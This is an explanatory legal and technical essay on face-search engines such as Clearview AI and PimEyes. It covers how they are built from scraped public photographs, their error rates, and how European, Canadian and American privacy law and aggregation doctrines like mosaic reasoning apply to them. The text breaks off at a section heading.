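# Can Law Constrain Dangerous Capabilities Built Entirely from Public Data?

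## How a face-search engine is built from public photographs

A face-search engine takes a photograph of a person and returns other photographs of the same person from across the web, each with a link to the page where it appeared. The best-known example belongs to Clearview AI, a New York company that Hoan Ton-That and Richard Schwartz founded in 2017 and that now sells searches to police forces and other government bodies. It is built from public data, such as staff pages, news pictures and open social media profiles. Public data here means material that anyone can view without breaking a law or bypassing a technical barrier, whether or not the law allows its reuse. With billions of these photographs and software that compares faces, someone holding a snapshot of a stranger can often learn the stranger's name in seconds. No single photograph provides that capability, so it is hard to identify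 the step at which anything went wrong.

Few people outside law enforcement had heard of Clearview until 18 January 2020, when *The Secretive Company That Might End Privacy as We Know It* (Hill, 2020) described in the New York Times an app that drew on more than three billion images. Lawsuits and official investigations followed on three continents while the collection grew. *Clearview AI*, a company profile by the trade publication Biometric Update, now lists 70 billion or more images. *Facial recognition firm Clearview AI tells investors it's seeking massive expansion* (The Washington Post, 2022) reported that the company had told investors in December 2021 that 100 billion photographs would be enough to ensure that "almost everyone in the world will be identifiable". That is about 14 photographs for every person on Earth. The claim was part of a fundraising pitch, and the newspaper could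 not establish how realistic it was.

Unlike Clearview, which restricts who may buy its searches, PimEyes does not limit itself to official customers. A Polish start-up launched it in 2017, and it has since changed owners and countries. Its home page, *Face Recognition Search Engine and Reverse Image Search*, describes the service as "available for everyone" and promises results in under five seconds, with the source of every match. The company presents the engine as a way for people to find pictures of themselves and protect their privacy, but the matching works just as well on a picture of somebody else.

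### From web page to search report

Details of Clearview's method became public through litigation. *ICO v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), an appeal ruling by the UK's Upper Tribunal on whether the UK regulator had power to act against the company, reproduces the facts a lower tribunal found after hearing from Clearview's general counsel.

The process begins with scraping, the automated copying of material from websites at scale. Clearview runs an open crawler, a program that moves from site to site copying images, and builds separate scrapers for individual websites with many useful pictures. It also gets images from contractors. Many websites use a small file, robots.txt, to ask crawlers to stay away. Clearview's in-house crawler skips sites that use this file to turn away search engines, but the contractors' scrapers ignore the file, which doesn't block access. None of the scrapers gets past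 a password. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in Chicago, noted in *In re Clearview AI* (2026) that the plaintiffs in an American class action alleged no hacking or trickery, only the scraping and analysis of photographs that anyone could already see online.

The scraper copies each image along with its web address, any caption, the name on the social media profile and a link to that profile. It also keeps the camera's location if the image file still records it, although most websites remove this information when a user uploads a picture. Clearview estimated in January 2022 that about 2% of its images included a location.

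A face detector, like the one in a phone camera, then separates pictures with faces from those without. Clearview discards the pictures without faces, though before 2022 it kept them without using them. A machine-learning algorithm turns each remaining face into a facial vector, also known in law as a biometric template or identifier. The vector is a list of numbers that work as coordinates, computed so that images of the same person lie close together. Engineers often measure closeness by the angle between two vectors *a* and *b*, using the cosine similarity *a·b* / (|*a*||*b*|), which approaches 1 as their directions converge. The vectors are specific to the algorithm that made them, so a competitor who obtained Clearview's could not use them to search in another system.

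Clearview stores the vectors in one database, the images in a second and the accompanying information in a third, with an identifier linking the records. It also indexes the vectors, filing similar ones near each other so that a search runs quickly. A match between two vectors shows only that two pictures probably contain the same face. The name comes from the page where one of the pictures appeared, which is why the records need to be linked.

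To search, a client uploads a photograph, called the probe image. The system computes its vector, compares it with the stored vectors and displays up to 120 results in order of similarity. A green circle marks a very close likeness and an amber circle marks a weaker one. Clearview leaves the client to judge whether a result shows the same person, according to the Upper Tribunal decision. The results include no probability that a match is right and no statement that anyone has been identified. The client can enlarge a picture, download it or open the page it came from. The Seventh Circuit observed that one search may reveal a person's identity, relationships, politics and religion, depending on what those pages contain.

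### What size does to a search

A search can succeed only if the person is in the database. Patrick Grother, who runs face recognition tests at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists this condition in his slides, *Face Recognition* (2026). An example in the slides suggests that modern algorithms need little else. Grother placed a 2004 portrait of himself among the photographs of 12 million other people and searched for it with later pictures. Current algorithms ranked the portrait first, with a high score, even when the search photograph was a full profile or a driving licence picture from 2021.

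Each photograph Clearview adds makes its engine more useful. The photograph may show someone whom no earlier search could have found, or it may give a better angle, a more recent face or a page with a fuller name for someone already in the collection. Ton-That told The Washington Post that every photograph in the collection was "a potential clue" that could clear an innocent person as well as catch a guilty one.

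The same growth produces more mistakes. Every system of this kind has a threshold, a similarity score above which it treats two faces as a match, and now and then two different people score above it. The share of such comparisons that go wrong is the false-match rate. If a database holds *N* faces and the false-match rate is *f*, one search makes *N* comparisons and the expected number of false matches is *N* × *f*. Clearview's database held 50 billion images in 2024, by the figure that Ton-That gave the trade publication Biometric Update. Suppose that each image holds one face and that the algorithm errs only once in a billion comparisons:

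50,000,000,000 × 0.000000001 = 50

If an algorithm made one false match in every billion comparisons, a search of 50 billion photographs would return about 50 photographs of the wrong people. This rate is an illustration, not a measurement of Clearview's algorithm, and it is a strict standard. At one error in a million, the expected number would be 50,000. In a database of 12 million faces, an algorithm that errs once in a billion comparisons would produce a false match in only about one search in eighty. The same algorithm produces more false matches in the larger database because each search makes about four thousand times as many comparisons.

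NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the probability of at least one false match as 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*. With 50 billion faces and a false-match rate of one in a billion, a false match is almost certain. Popular versions of this arithmetic tend to omit NIST's caveat that the formula fits algorithms that treat a search as *N* separate comparisons. A significant minority work differently, and some of them hold the rate of false results constant as the database grows. The estimate of 50 false matches is rough for other reasons too. Fifty billion images is only six or seven per living person, so the 50 matches might be a few lookalikes who each appear several times. The false-match rate also varies between groups. For one algorithm at a fixed threshold, Grother shows rates among men aged 20 to 35 ranging from about one in 24,000 to about one in 1,550, depending on the region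 where they were born.

An operator can raise the threshold, but the system will then miss more true matches. Clearview sets a high threshold, and its system returns nothing when no stored image meets it. If the right person is in the database, the true matches should usually rank above the false ones, and a careful user can check them against the linked pages. *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (2024) points out that any result must be wrong when the right person is absent. In that case, a larger database produces a wrong match that looks more convincing.

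Witnesses do not reliably catch the error. Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, searched collections of 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 police photographs for the closest lookalike of a person who was not in them. They then placed each lookalike in a lineup with the same five other faces. Participants picked the lookalike more often, and more confidently, when it came from a larger collection. All the pictures showed Black men and only eight people served as suspects, so the size of the effect may differ in other settings. Clearview's collection is some two million times larger than the largest one tested, so its lookalikes may mislead witnesses even more often.

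### The legal vocabulary

Most of the European cases against face-search engines rest on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on how organisations may use information about people. The United Kingdom kept its own version after leaving the EU. The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Biometric data is a narrower category of personal data that results from technical processing of someone's physical or behavioural characteristics and allows or confirms that person's unique identification. The GDPR forbids using biometric data to identify people unless a listed exception applies, such as explicit consent.

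Both categories appear in Clearview's pipeline. In the facts the Upper Tribunal reproduced, nobody disputed that the stored images and attached information were personal data, and the lower tribunal held that the vectors were biometric data. A face therefore moves into a more tightly regulated category when software turns it into numbers, even though the photograph is unchanged and still public. The lower tribunal also counted nearly every step, from scraping to indexing, as "processing", the GDPR's word for doing almost anything with personal data. Clearview was the database's "controller", the party that decides why and how the data is processed.

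A data protection authority is the public body that enforces such a law. It can investigate an organisation, order it to change what it does, and fine it. In May 2022, Britain's authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), fined Clearview about £7.5 million and issued an enforcement notice. Clearview has contested the ICO's power to do either. In December 2025 the company won permission to take the dispute to the Court of Appeal, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

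The plaintiffs in the American class action relied on state law, above all the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires companies to get people's consent before collecting their facial data. In 2022 the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, obtained a consent order against Clearview. A consent order is a settlement that a judge turns into a court order, so a party that later breaks its terms answers to the court. This one let Clearview keep its database, but it permanently bars the company from giving private parties access except in compliance with the Illinois act, and it required Clearview to let Illinois residents opt out.

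### Three questions for any legal tool

The ACLU order achieved its purpose, but Clearview can still identify strangers for the police. Whether the law "worked" against the company therefore depends on which of three questions we ask.

The law may not apply to a face-search engine, because a statute may exempt public information, protect the collection of photographs as a form of expression, or not cover a company with no office in the country. In Britain, Clearview has fought hardest over the last point, which can be argued for years before any court considers what the company did.

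A fine would not remove the capability, because it leaves the database intact. An order to delete photographs removes the copies but not the originals, which stay on the web where a crawler can collect them again. Even an order to destroy everything Clearview owns would not stop PimEyes or the smaller public engines that Grother names, because they draw on the same open web and the method is publicly known.

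A regulator may win on the law and choose an order that would work, but still struggle to enforce it because the company has no staff or bank account within reach, or no intention of complying. In *Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt* ("A ban that nobody enforces"), Koever (2026) reported in October that PimEyes was carrying on as before, more than a year after an EU ban on certain biometric face databases took effect, and that the responsible agency in Germany was saying little about it.

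Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, raise the same questions because their developers build them in a similar way. A developer gathers an enormous quantity of text, much of it public, and trains a model that can do things no single page would let a reader do. Some of those things are dangerous, even though each page may be lawful to read. The two technologies are also beginning to be used together. In *This AI can search the web and piece together your life* (September 2026), Lacsina reported that Clearview is testing an AI tool that starts from a face match and then searches for the person's possible addresses, employers, aliases and associates. The comparison has a limit, which mostly affects remedies. Clearview keeps each photograph as a separate record that it can find and erase, whereas a trained model has no such record for each page it learned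 from. Training spreads what the model learns across its weights, the many numbers that make it up.

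## What "publicly available" means in law

Clearview AI told Canadian privacy regulators that it had not sought anyone's consent because it collects "nothing more than information available to the public". The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its counterparts in Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta rejected that answer in their *Joint investigation of Clearview AI, Inc* (2021). Both sides accepted that anyone could view the photographs Clearview collected, but they disagreed about what follows from that, partly because "public" has at least four meanings in these cases.

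### Four meanings of "public"

A photograph is technically accessible if anyone can open the page it appears on without a password or a workaround. That depends only on how the website is set up, and it doesn't make copying the photograph lawful. Anyone can view a picture on a newspaper's home page, but reprinting it without a licence or a legal exception infringes the copyright.

Privacy law may restrict the use of a photograph even when copyright, contract and computer law allow copying it. In 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a research dataset of about a million pictures from the photo site Flickr. The photographers had published them under Creative Commons licences, which permit reuse, but Illinois residents whose faces appeared in the dataset brought their own claims under the state's biometric privacy act. In 2020 a federal judge let the case continue.

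Privacy law, or at least its consent requirement, exempts some information that the person concerned never chose to publish. *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)* (2026), from the Court of Appeal for British Columbia, sets out the province's list of exempt sources. One is any registry the public has a right to consult, if a law authorises the collection of the information. A register of land ownership is an obvious example. Owners can't opt out of it, yet a company may collect their names from it without asking them.

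People can also make information public deliberately, for example by posting a self-portrait on an open profile. British Columbia's list does not cover such a self-portrait, so the province protects some pictures that people chose to make public while exempting some facts that they had no choice about.

### The argument, premise by premise

Clearview's defence is a version of the common argument that anyone may use something because it is public. This argument needs four premises.

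1. Anyone can view the photograph.
2. A person whose photograph anyone can view has given up control over what strangers do with it.
3. Whatever anyone may view, anyone may copy and keep.
4. Whoever may keep a photograph may compute anything from it and use the result for any purpose.

If all four premises hold, a face-search company doesn't need anyone's permission. The premise about viewing is largely true of Clearview's collection, since its scrapers do not get past passwords. The other three are claims about law, and different legal systems reject different ones.

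### Europe: no exemption for public data

The GDPR has no general exemption for public data. Article 14 implies that the regulation covers such data, because it requires an organisation that obtains personal data from a source other than the person concerned to tell that person where the data came from and whether the source was publicly accessible.

The EU's Court of Justice held in 2008, under the law that the GDPR later replaced, that data protection law still applies to personal information that has already been published. Two Finnish companies, Satakunnan Markkinapörssi and Satamedia, had taken tax records that Finnish law makes public, printed the incomes of about 1.2 million people in a newspaper, and sold the same figures by text message. The court reasoned that a general exception for published information would largely deprive the law of its effect.

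A company that scrapes faces in Europe therefore needs one of the six legal grounds in Article 6. It can't realistically get consent from millions of strangers, which leaves Article 6(1)(f), known as legitimate interests. This ground has three parts:

- The organisation must pursue a legitimate interest, either its own or someone else's.
- The processing must be necessary for that interest. If a less intrusive method would work as well, the ground fails.
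- The interests and fundamental rights of the people concerned must not override the organisation's interest. Children's interests carry particular weight.

Whether a photograph is public matters mainly in the last part, as evidence of what people could reasonably expect. Its being public may help a company, but it isn't decisive.

Clearview's commercial motive did not by itself rule out a legitimate interest. In 2024 the Court of Justice accepted, in a case about a Dutch tennis association that sold its members' details to sponsors, that a commercial interest can be legitimate if it is lawful. The harder part for Clearview was the balancing of its interest against the rights and interests of the people in the photographs. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined the company €20 million in October 2022, reasoning that people who put photographs online do not expect a company to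 use those photographs in a face-recognition system that states can use for policing. The CNIL also counted the scale and intrusiveness of the collection against the company.

Facial vectors need a second justification because Article 9 of the GDPR bans using biometric data to identify people. The exception closest to Clearview's argument, Article 9(2)(e), covers personal data "manifestly made public by the data subject", meaning the person the data is about. Scraped faces fit that wording badly in several ways.

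Friends, employers and newspapers upload many of the pictures, so the person shown often did not publish them. Even a person's own upload may not count. In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the Court of Justice read the exception strictly, requiring an explicit choice, made with full knowledge of the facts, to open the data to an unlimited number of people. A profile that is open only because the owner never changed the default setting would not meet that standard.

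The last difficulty is that someone who posts a portrait has published a photograph, not the facial vector that a company later computes from it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, draws this distinction in its guidelines on police use of facial recognition. It considers that a person who has manifestly made a photograph public has not also made public the biometric data extracted from it. To do that, the person would have to publish the biometric template itself.

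Hardly anyone publishes a template, so under the board's reading the exception almost never applies to face recognition. A company could reply that the exception covers processing that "relates to" published data, and that measuring a published portrait does. The guidelines do not bind courts, and they interpret a parallel exception in the EU's law on police data. Still, this reply would not have been enough for Clearview, because the company also lacked an Article 6 ground and the reply would not cover pictures uploaded by people other than their subjects. The Italian and Greek authorities in 2022 and the Dutch authority in 2024 all found that Clearview had broken Article 9. In Britain the dispute is still about whether the law applies to Clearview at all. Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* that the company denies its technology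 monitors behaviour.

### Canada: a short list of sources, then a test of purpose

Clearview could point to an exception for publicly available information in Canadian privacy statutes. The federal, Alberta and British Columbia laws require an organisation to get consent before it collects, uses or discloses personal information, but not if the information is "publicly available". The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada distinguishes this legal term from the everyday idea of "publicly accessible" information. Regulations define the term by listing sources, so a page that anyone can read is outside the exception unless it comes from a listed source.

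Clearview relied on the entry for publications. In British Columbia's regulation, this entry covers personal information in print or electronic publications that the public can obtain, such as magazines, books and newspapers. The company argued that the definition could hardly be broader and included public blogs, social media and any other public website. It also argued that people have little expectation of privacy in what is in public view, and that a narrow reading would restrict freedom of expression.

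The regulators began with the fact that Canadian courts treat privacy laws as quasi-constitutional, and so read the rights in them broadly and the exceptions narrowly. Social media also differ from books and newspapers because a profile changes all the time, and its owner can edit it, delete it or close it to strangers. If every accessible page counted as a publication, people would lose that control as soon as someone scraped their profiles. This answers the premise that people give up control of whatever they make visible, because someone who can still take a picture down has kept some control over it.

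The federal exception for publications also requires that the individual provided the information, and Alberta's requires that it be reasonable to assume they did. British Columbia's has no such requirement. The regulators thought it inevitable that third parties had uploaded many of the images that Clearview's automated tools collected. The federal and Alberta exceptions would not have covered those images even if social media had counted as publications.

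Quebec's law has no comparable exception. It exempts only information "which by law is public", and no Quebec statute makes a photograph public merely because someone posted it online.

In February 2026 the Court of Appeal for British Columbia upheld the provincial commissioner's order, which rested on the joint report. The law gives magazines, books and newspapers as examples of publications, and the court applied the ordinary rule that anything added to such a list must be of the same kind. Social media did not qualify because users create most of its content, whereas authors create most of the content of the listed publications. The court considered it irrelevant that newspapers post on social media or that their own sites carry readers' comments.

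The other entries on the list supported a narrow reading because they carry safeguards that a scraped social media profile lacks. Telephone and professional directories qualify only if people may refuse to appear in them, and registries qualify only if a law authorises the collection.

The court asked only whether the commissioner's reading of the regulation was reasonable, not whether it was the best one. Alberta's Court of King's Bench had also found the narrow reading reasonable in 2025, but it held the resulting restriction unconstitutional (Mondaq, *Clearview AI v Alberta*). In April 2026, Clearview applied to the Supreme Court of Canada for permission to appeal the British Columbia ruling (docket, *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia*, 2026).

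British Columbia's exception expressly covers electronic newspapers, and Clearview's collection includes news pictures, so the company might not need consent to copy a photograph from a newspaper's website. The court's distinction between authors and users would not help the commissioner there. A second rule, about purpose, matters more for those pictures.

Under British Columbia's statute, an organisation that handles personal information must have a purpose that a reasonable person would find appropriate in the situation. BLG's *Beyond BC*, a law firm's commentary on the ruling, stresses that this requirement applies whether or not an exception to consent does. The joint report listed five considerations that courts use:

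- how sensitive the information is;
- whether the organisation has a legitimate need;
- whether the collection would meet that need effectively;
- whether a less invasive method would do the job at similar cost and with similar benefit;
- whether the loss of privacy is proportionate to the benefit.

Clearview described its purpose as helping the police, and pointed to cases of murder, child exploitation and terrorism. The regulators described it as the "mass identification and surveillance of individuals by a private entity". They found this purpose inappropriate because it had nothing to do with why people had posted the pictures, was often to the detriment of the people shown, and exposed them to misidentification and data breaches, although the vast majority would never be implicated in a crime. They also objected that Clearview had taken the pictures from websites it had no arrangement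 with, several of which had complained.

The point about detriment is weak because it would count against any effective police tool, since all such tools work to the detriment of the people they catch. The point about everyone else is stronger. To find one suspect, Clearview measures and keeps the faces of millions of people who are not suspected of anything, including children, and the regulators noted that it keeps them even after the original picture is no longer online. In their view, asking permission would not have fixed this, because consent cannot make an inappropriate purpose appropriate.

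The court found the description of Clearview's purpose both reasonable and accurate. It held that selling information to the police did not turn a commercial purpose into law enforcement. Clearview had also disclaimed responsibility for any harm that prosecutions caused. The court said this reasoning did not rule out every commercial purpose.

Canada may soon move closer to the European model. The federal government introduced Bill C-36 in June 2026 to replace the private-sector part of its privacy statute. The bill would let an organisation act without consent where its legitimate interest outweighs any reasonably foreseeable adverse effect on the individual. Fasken's *Bill C-36* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, links the wider exceptions to training AI models on publicly accessible information. According to another firm's guide, Osler's *The Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act (Bill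 C-36)* (2026), the exception would apply only where a reasonable person would expect the activity, and the organisation would first have to assess the activity's effect on privacy. A face-search company would probably fail the expectation requirement, for the reasons the CNIL gave. The bill would also keep the test of appropriate purposes, with a penalty of up to 10 million Canadian dollars or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

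### The United States: broad exemptions, and one law about faces

The United States has no general federal privacy statute for businesses, and the states that have passed one usually exempt publicly available information. California's Consumer Privacy Act has a typically broad exemption. It covers information from government records and information that a business reasonably believes the consumer or widely distributed media lawfully made available to the general public. It also covers information passed on by someone the consumer disclosed it to without restricting the audience. An open social media profile easily qualifies. The test is what the business could reasonably believe, so it need not find out whether each person meant to publish.

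California limits the exemption by not counting biometric information as publicly available if a business collects it without the consumer's knowledge. Virginia's 2021 statute, by contrast, excludes photographs and data generated from them from its definition of biometric data. The same facial vector can therefore be covered by one state's rules but not another's.

The best-known American ruling on scraping, *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, concerns the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking statute that penalises anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization". hiQ, a small analytics company, copied public LinkedIn profiles and used them to predict which employees were likely to leave their jobs. In 2017, LinkedIn put up technical blocks and sent a letter demanding that hiQ stop. hiQ asked a court to keep its access open while the case ran.

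The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, sided with hiQ in 2019 and again in 2022, after the Supreme Court had told it to reconsider. The court compared a password to a gate, and someone who gets past it without permission may be breaking the act. A page open to the whole internet has no gate, so a visitor needs no authorisation and the owner has none to withdraw. Because the court was ruling only on a preliminary injunction, hiQ only had to raise serious questions on this point.

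The court in *hiQ*, which is often cited for the proposition that scraping public data is legal, said that website owners might have other claims, such as copyright infringement or breach of contract. In November 2022 the trial judge found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the following month hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment against it. Contract claims can also fail, as in 2024, when the same judge held that Meta's terms did not prohibit a data company, Bright Data, from scraping public pages while logged out.

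*hiQ* therefore supports the premise about copying, but only for one statute. The dispute was between two companies, and no LinkedIn member sued. Under *hiQ*, a cease-and-desist letter does not turn viewing an open page into hacking, but Canadian regulators treated the letters that Google, Facebook and other sites had sent to Clearview as a point against the company.

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 (BIPA) has no exception for publicly available data and does not need one, because it regulates "biometric identifiers" rather than photographs. It limits these to retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry. Before a private company obtains one, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. The company must also publish a schedule for destroying the identifiers, and it may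 not sell or otherwise profit from them.

A person can sue a company that violated their rights for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted intentionally or recklessly. The Illinois Supreme Court held in 2019 that the person does not have to show any further injury. The total grows quickly when many people are affected, although a 2024 amendment limits each person to one recovery for repeated collection by the same method.

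The act excludes photographs from the definition of a biometric identifier, so Google, Facebook and the photo service Shutterfly argued that it must also exclude measurements taken from photographs. Federal courts rejected this argument. The act's list of identifiers includes "scan of face geometry" without specifying that the face must be live, and software can scan a face in a picture as well as one in a room. Under this reading, the act applies to Clearview even though the photographs it scans may have been on open pages for years, because the scan is new and the person has not released it.

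### The case for free reuse

Much of what people value on the internet depends on copying public pages without asking. Search engines copy billions of them, including names and faces. The Internet Archive keeps pages that their owners have deleted, and historians and courts rely on it. Scraping also supports price comparison, market analysis and research on large bodies of text, according to an article on the legal site Mondaq. If each person mentioned on a page had to consent first, none of these could work at near their present size. In *hiQ*, the Ninth Circuit warned that large platforms might become information monopolies if they could decide who may collect data they display to everyone.

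Even face search has public uses outside policing. In 2023 the makers of a German podcast asked Michael Colborne, a journalist who works with the investigative group Bellingcat, to look for Daniela Klette, a suspected member of the Red Army Faction militant group who had been in hiding for about thirty years. PimEyes matched old wanted pictures to photographs of a capoeira group in Berlin. Police arrested her there in February 2024, after what they described as a tip from the public. Nobody drafting a list of exempt sources could have known in advance that those capoeira pictures would matter.

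Clearview told the Canadian regulators that its app was essentially an image search engine, and that being found through it did a person no more harm than a Google search of their name. It asked why they were treating it differently from Google. The regulators replied that they were investigating Clearview and would express no opinion on anyone else. That answer was weak, because under their reading of the law a social media page is no more exempt for Google than for Clearview.

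Privacy and data protection laws apply to search engines. The Court of Justice held in 2014 that Google is responsible for the personal data in its results and must sometimes remove links from the results of a search for a person's name. According to Global News' *Privacy watchdog takes Google to court over ‘right to be forgotten’ case* (2026), Canada's privacy commissioner has asked the Federal Court to order Google to de-list particular results after the company refused to follow the office's recommendations.

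Looking someone up on Google also usually requires knowing their name or some other fact about them, whereas a face-search engine starts from their face. People cannot help showing their faces in the street, so face search removes the anonymity of strangers. The difference is one of degree, since ordinary search engines can match images too, but it directly affects what people could expect when they posted a picture.

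Lawmakers have mostly based exceptions for journalism, archives and research on the purpose for which information is used. The GDPR requires member states to reconcile data protection with journalism, and has special provisions for archiving in the public interest and for research. Bill C-36, as published by the Government of Canada, would not apply to information that an organisation handles solely for journalistic, artistic or literary purposes. Price comparison rarely needs an exception, because product prices are not usually personal data.

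The limits of such exceptions are uncertain. After the 2008 ruling, the Finnish courts decided that printing tax data on 1.2 million people went beyond journalism, and in 2017 the European Court of Human Rights accepted the ban that followed. A reporter looking for one fugitive has a much stronger claim. But the exception protects the reporter's search more clearly than it protects the company that made the search possible by scanning the faces of a great many other people.

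### What decides the outcome

Under the GDPR, the source of a photograph has very little bearing on whether a company may process it. Whether the company has a ground under Article 6 depends on its purpose, and deriving a facial vector from the photograph brings in the stricter rule of Article 9. A company that scraped portraits only to study changes in photographic style could argue for legitimate interests, and might not have to satisfy Article 9 if it did not process the faces to identify anyone.

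In Canada, whether a company needs consent to use data depends on where the data came from, but its purpose must be acceptable either way. The British Columbia court would probably have ruled against Clearview even if it had accepted that social media are publications, because its finding on Clearview's purpose did not depend on that question.

Under most American state privacy laws, whether information counts as publicly available depends on its source, though there are exceptions, such as California's for biometric information collected without the consumer's knowledge. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) instead regulates what is derived from the information, so it covers a face scan even if the photograph was public. BIPA would let Clearview keep every photograph, caption and link it has scraped without a release from anyone, but the company could not use scans of Illinois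 residents' faces to search the photographs.

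## When lawful pieces add up to something the law restricts

A collection can be unlawful even when every piece of it is lawful to hold, because a whole can have properties that none of its parts has. Stalking is a familiar example. Waiting outside a building is legal on any given day, but in many places it becomes a crime if someone repeatedly does it to target the same person and causes fear. Many defences of scraping therefore rest on an invalid inference when they argue that a collection, and anything built from it, must be lawful because each piece is. That inference would also rule out a rule like Illinois's on face scans.

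A collection can be unlawful even if every piece in it is lawful, but anyone who wants to restrict it has to point to a rule that applies to the whole collection. American law has several such rules, though most bind the government and not private builders such as Clearview.

### Practical obscurity

The FBI keeps rap sheets on millions of people, listing their arrests, charges, convictions and imprisonments. The bureau compiles them from information supplied by local, state and federal agencies, according to FIRE's *United States Department of Justice et al. v. Reporters Committee*, a case summary from a free-speech group. In the 1970s, a CBS News correspondent and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press asked for the rap sheets of several brothers named Medico under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request records from federal agencies. The FBI released the files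 of the brothers who had died but withheld that of Charles Medico, the only one still living.

The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee For Freedom of the Press* points out that arrests and convictions are public record and that the correspondent could have looked for them at local courthouses. The Supreme Court still sided unanimously with the FBI in 1989. The U.S. Department of Justice, in *Reporters Committee Decided Broadly* (1989), called the ruling a "strikingly broad victory". The Court reasoned that people had some real privacy because anyone trying to assemble a rap sheet from its sources would have to search courthouses and police stations around the country. Lawyers call this idea practical obscurity. Schulz, in *U.S. Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee*, defines it as the idea that information in court records can be so hard to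 find that the law should recognise a privacy interest in keeping collections of it from disclosure.

Every fact in a rap sheet may already be available in courthouse records. The rap sheet only saves the effort of searching for those facts, so the privacy protection depends on how much effort the search would otherwise take. When courts put their files online, searching becomes easier and the protection weakens, even if nobody has decided that people should have less privacy.

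The ruling interprets an exemption that lets federal agencies withhold law enforcement records. It does not stop a private company from visiting the courthouses and compiling the same history. American background-check companies do this as a business, under a separate statute that allows them to compile the histories but regulates the accuracy and use of their reports.

### Mosaic reasoning

Police attached a GPS tracker to Antoine Jones's car and followed it for four weeks. The car travelled on public roads, and the Supreme Court had held in 1983 that drivers cannot expect their movements there to be private. The government argued that if police may watch one trip without a warrant, they may watch a hundred.

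The federal appeals court in Washington rejected that argument in 2010. It reasoned that trips reveal more together than separately, like the tiles of a mosaic. In the court's example, one visit to a gynaecologist reveals little about a woman, but a visit to a baby-supply shop a few weeks later may suggest that she is pregnant. The court also denied that drivers expose a month of movements to the public, because no stranger sees the whole month unless they set out to follow the car. If a passer-by had an independent one-in-ten chance of noticing each of 60 trips, the probability of noticing all 60 would be 0.1^60, which is effectively zero.

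In *United States v. Jones* (2012), all nine U.S. Supreme Court Justices agreed that the police had conducted a search, the constitutional term for an intrusion that normally requires a warrant, but they disagreed about why, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Jones*. The majority relied on the fact that the police had physically attached the tracking device. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for four Justices, relied on the length of the tracking and would have allowed short-term monitoring on public streets. Justice Sonia Sotomayor joined the majority but was also troubled by the monitoring itself. *What's the Status of the Mosaic Theory After Jones?* (2012), published on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy on the day of the ruling, noted that a majority of the Justices appeared ready to accept mosaic reasoning in some form.

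The Court went further in *Carpenter v. United States* in 2018. Police had obtained 127 days of records showing which phone masts Timothy Carpenter's phone had connected to. In FindLaw's text of the opinion, the Court described such records as "detailed, encyclopedic, and effortlessly compiled". It held that people can reasonably expect privacy in the whole of their physical movements. The Court called its ruling narrow, and the UNC School of Government's *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) lists what the decision does not cover, including ordinary surveillance tools such as security cameras.

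Critics of mosaic reasoning ask how much information must be combined before the law restricts it. Alito considered four weeks of tracking too long, but his opinion didn't say how long would have been acceptable. The U.S. Supreme Court faced the question again in *Chatrie v. United States*, decided in June 2026. Police investigating a robbery at a Virginia credit union had asked Google which phones were within 150 metres of the building around the time of the crime. They narrowed the list in stages to three names, including Okello Chatrie's. A lower court had held that obtaining only two hours of location data did not count as a search.

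The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three and declined to set any minimum. One reason it gave, quoted on the privacy-law blog TeachPrivacy, is that an officer cannot know in advance what surveillance will turn up. *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (Kerr, 2026) supported the government, but it too had urged the Court not to decide the matter by how short the period was. Alito dissented and warned of "seismic waves" through search law, in a passage that CyberScoop quotes.

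*Chatrie* makes the number of tiles less important. The U.S. Supreme Court thought its approach made even more sense when officers can pick the few records they want from an "all-encompassing database". Each face search also draws a short list of results from a whole collection. The parallel isn't exact, because the Court also stressed that people use Google's location history as a kind of private journal, which a picture on a newspaper's website is not.

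All three rulings apply the Fourth Amendment, which restricts the government, so they did not require Google or the phone companies to stop collecting locations. After *Chatrie*, police can still obtain the data with a valid warrant, as Macdonald (2026) explains in *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone’s location trail*.

### Classification by compilation

Government secrecy rules deal most directly with lawful pieces that add up to something restricted. Executive Order 13526, published as the White House's *Classified National Security Information* (2009), lets officials classify a compilation of individually unclassified items. NASA's version of the rule, in LegalFix's *§ 1203.302*, requires the compilation to reveal "an additional association or relationship" that itself meets the standards for classification and that the individual items do not already reveal.

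Suppose three unclassified files contain a fuel order, a hotel booking for forty people and a notice closing some airspace. Together they might reveal the date and place of a military operation, though none would alone. A list of a thousand hotel bookings would not qualify for classification if it revealed no such connection. The rule therefore requires the compilation to reveal something new, whereas practical obscurity can protect a rap sheet that only gathers old facts in one place.

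Officials can apply this power only to information that the federal government owns, produces or controls, according to The IT Law Wiki. A journalist who puts the same facts together from public sources has not compiled a classified document under the order.

### The Nth Country Experiment

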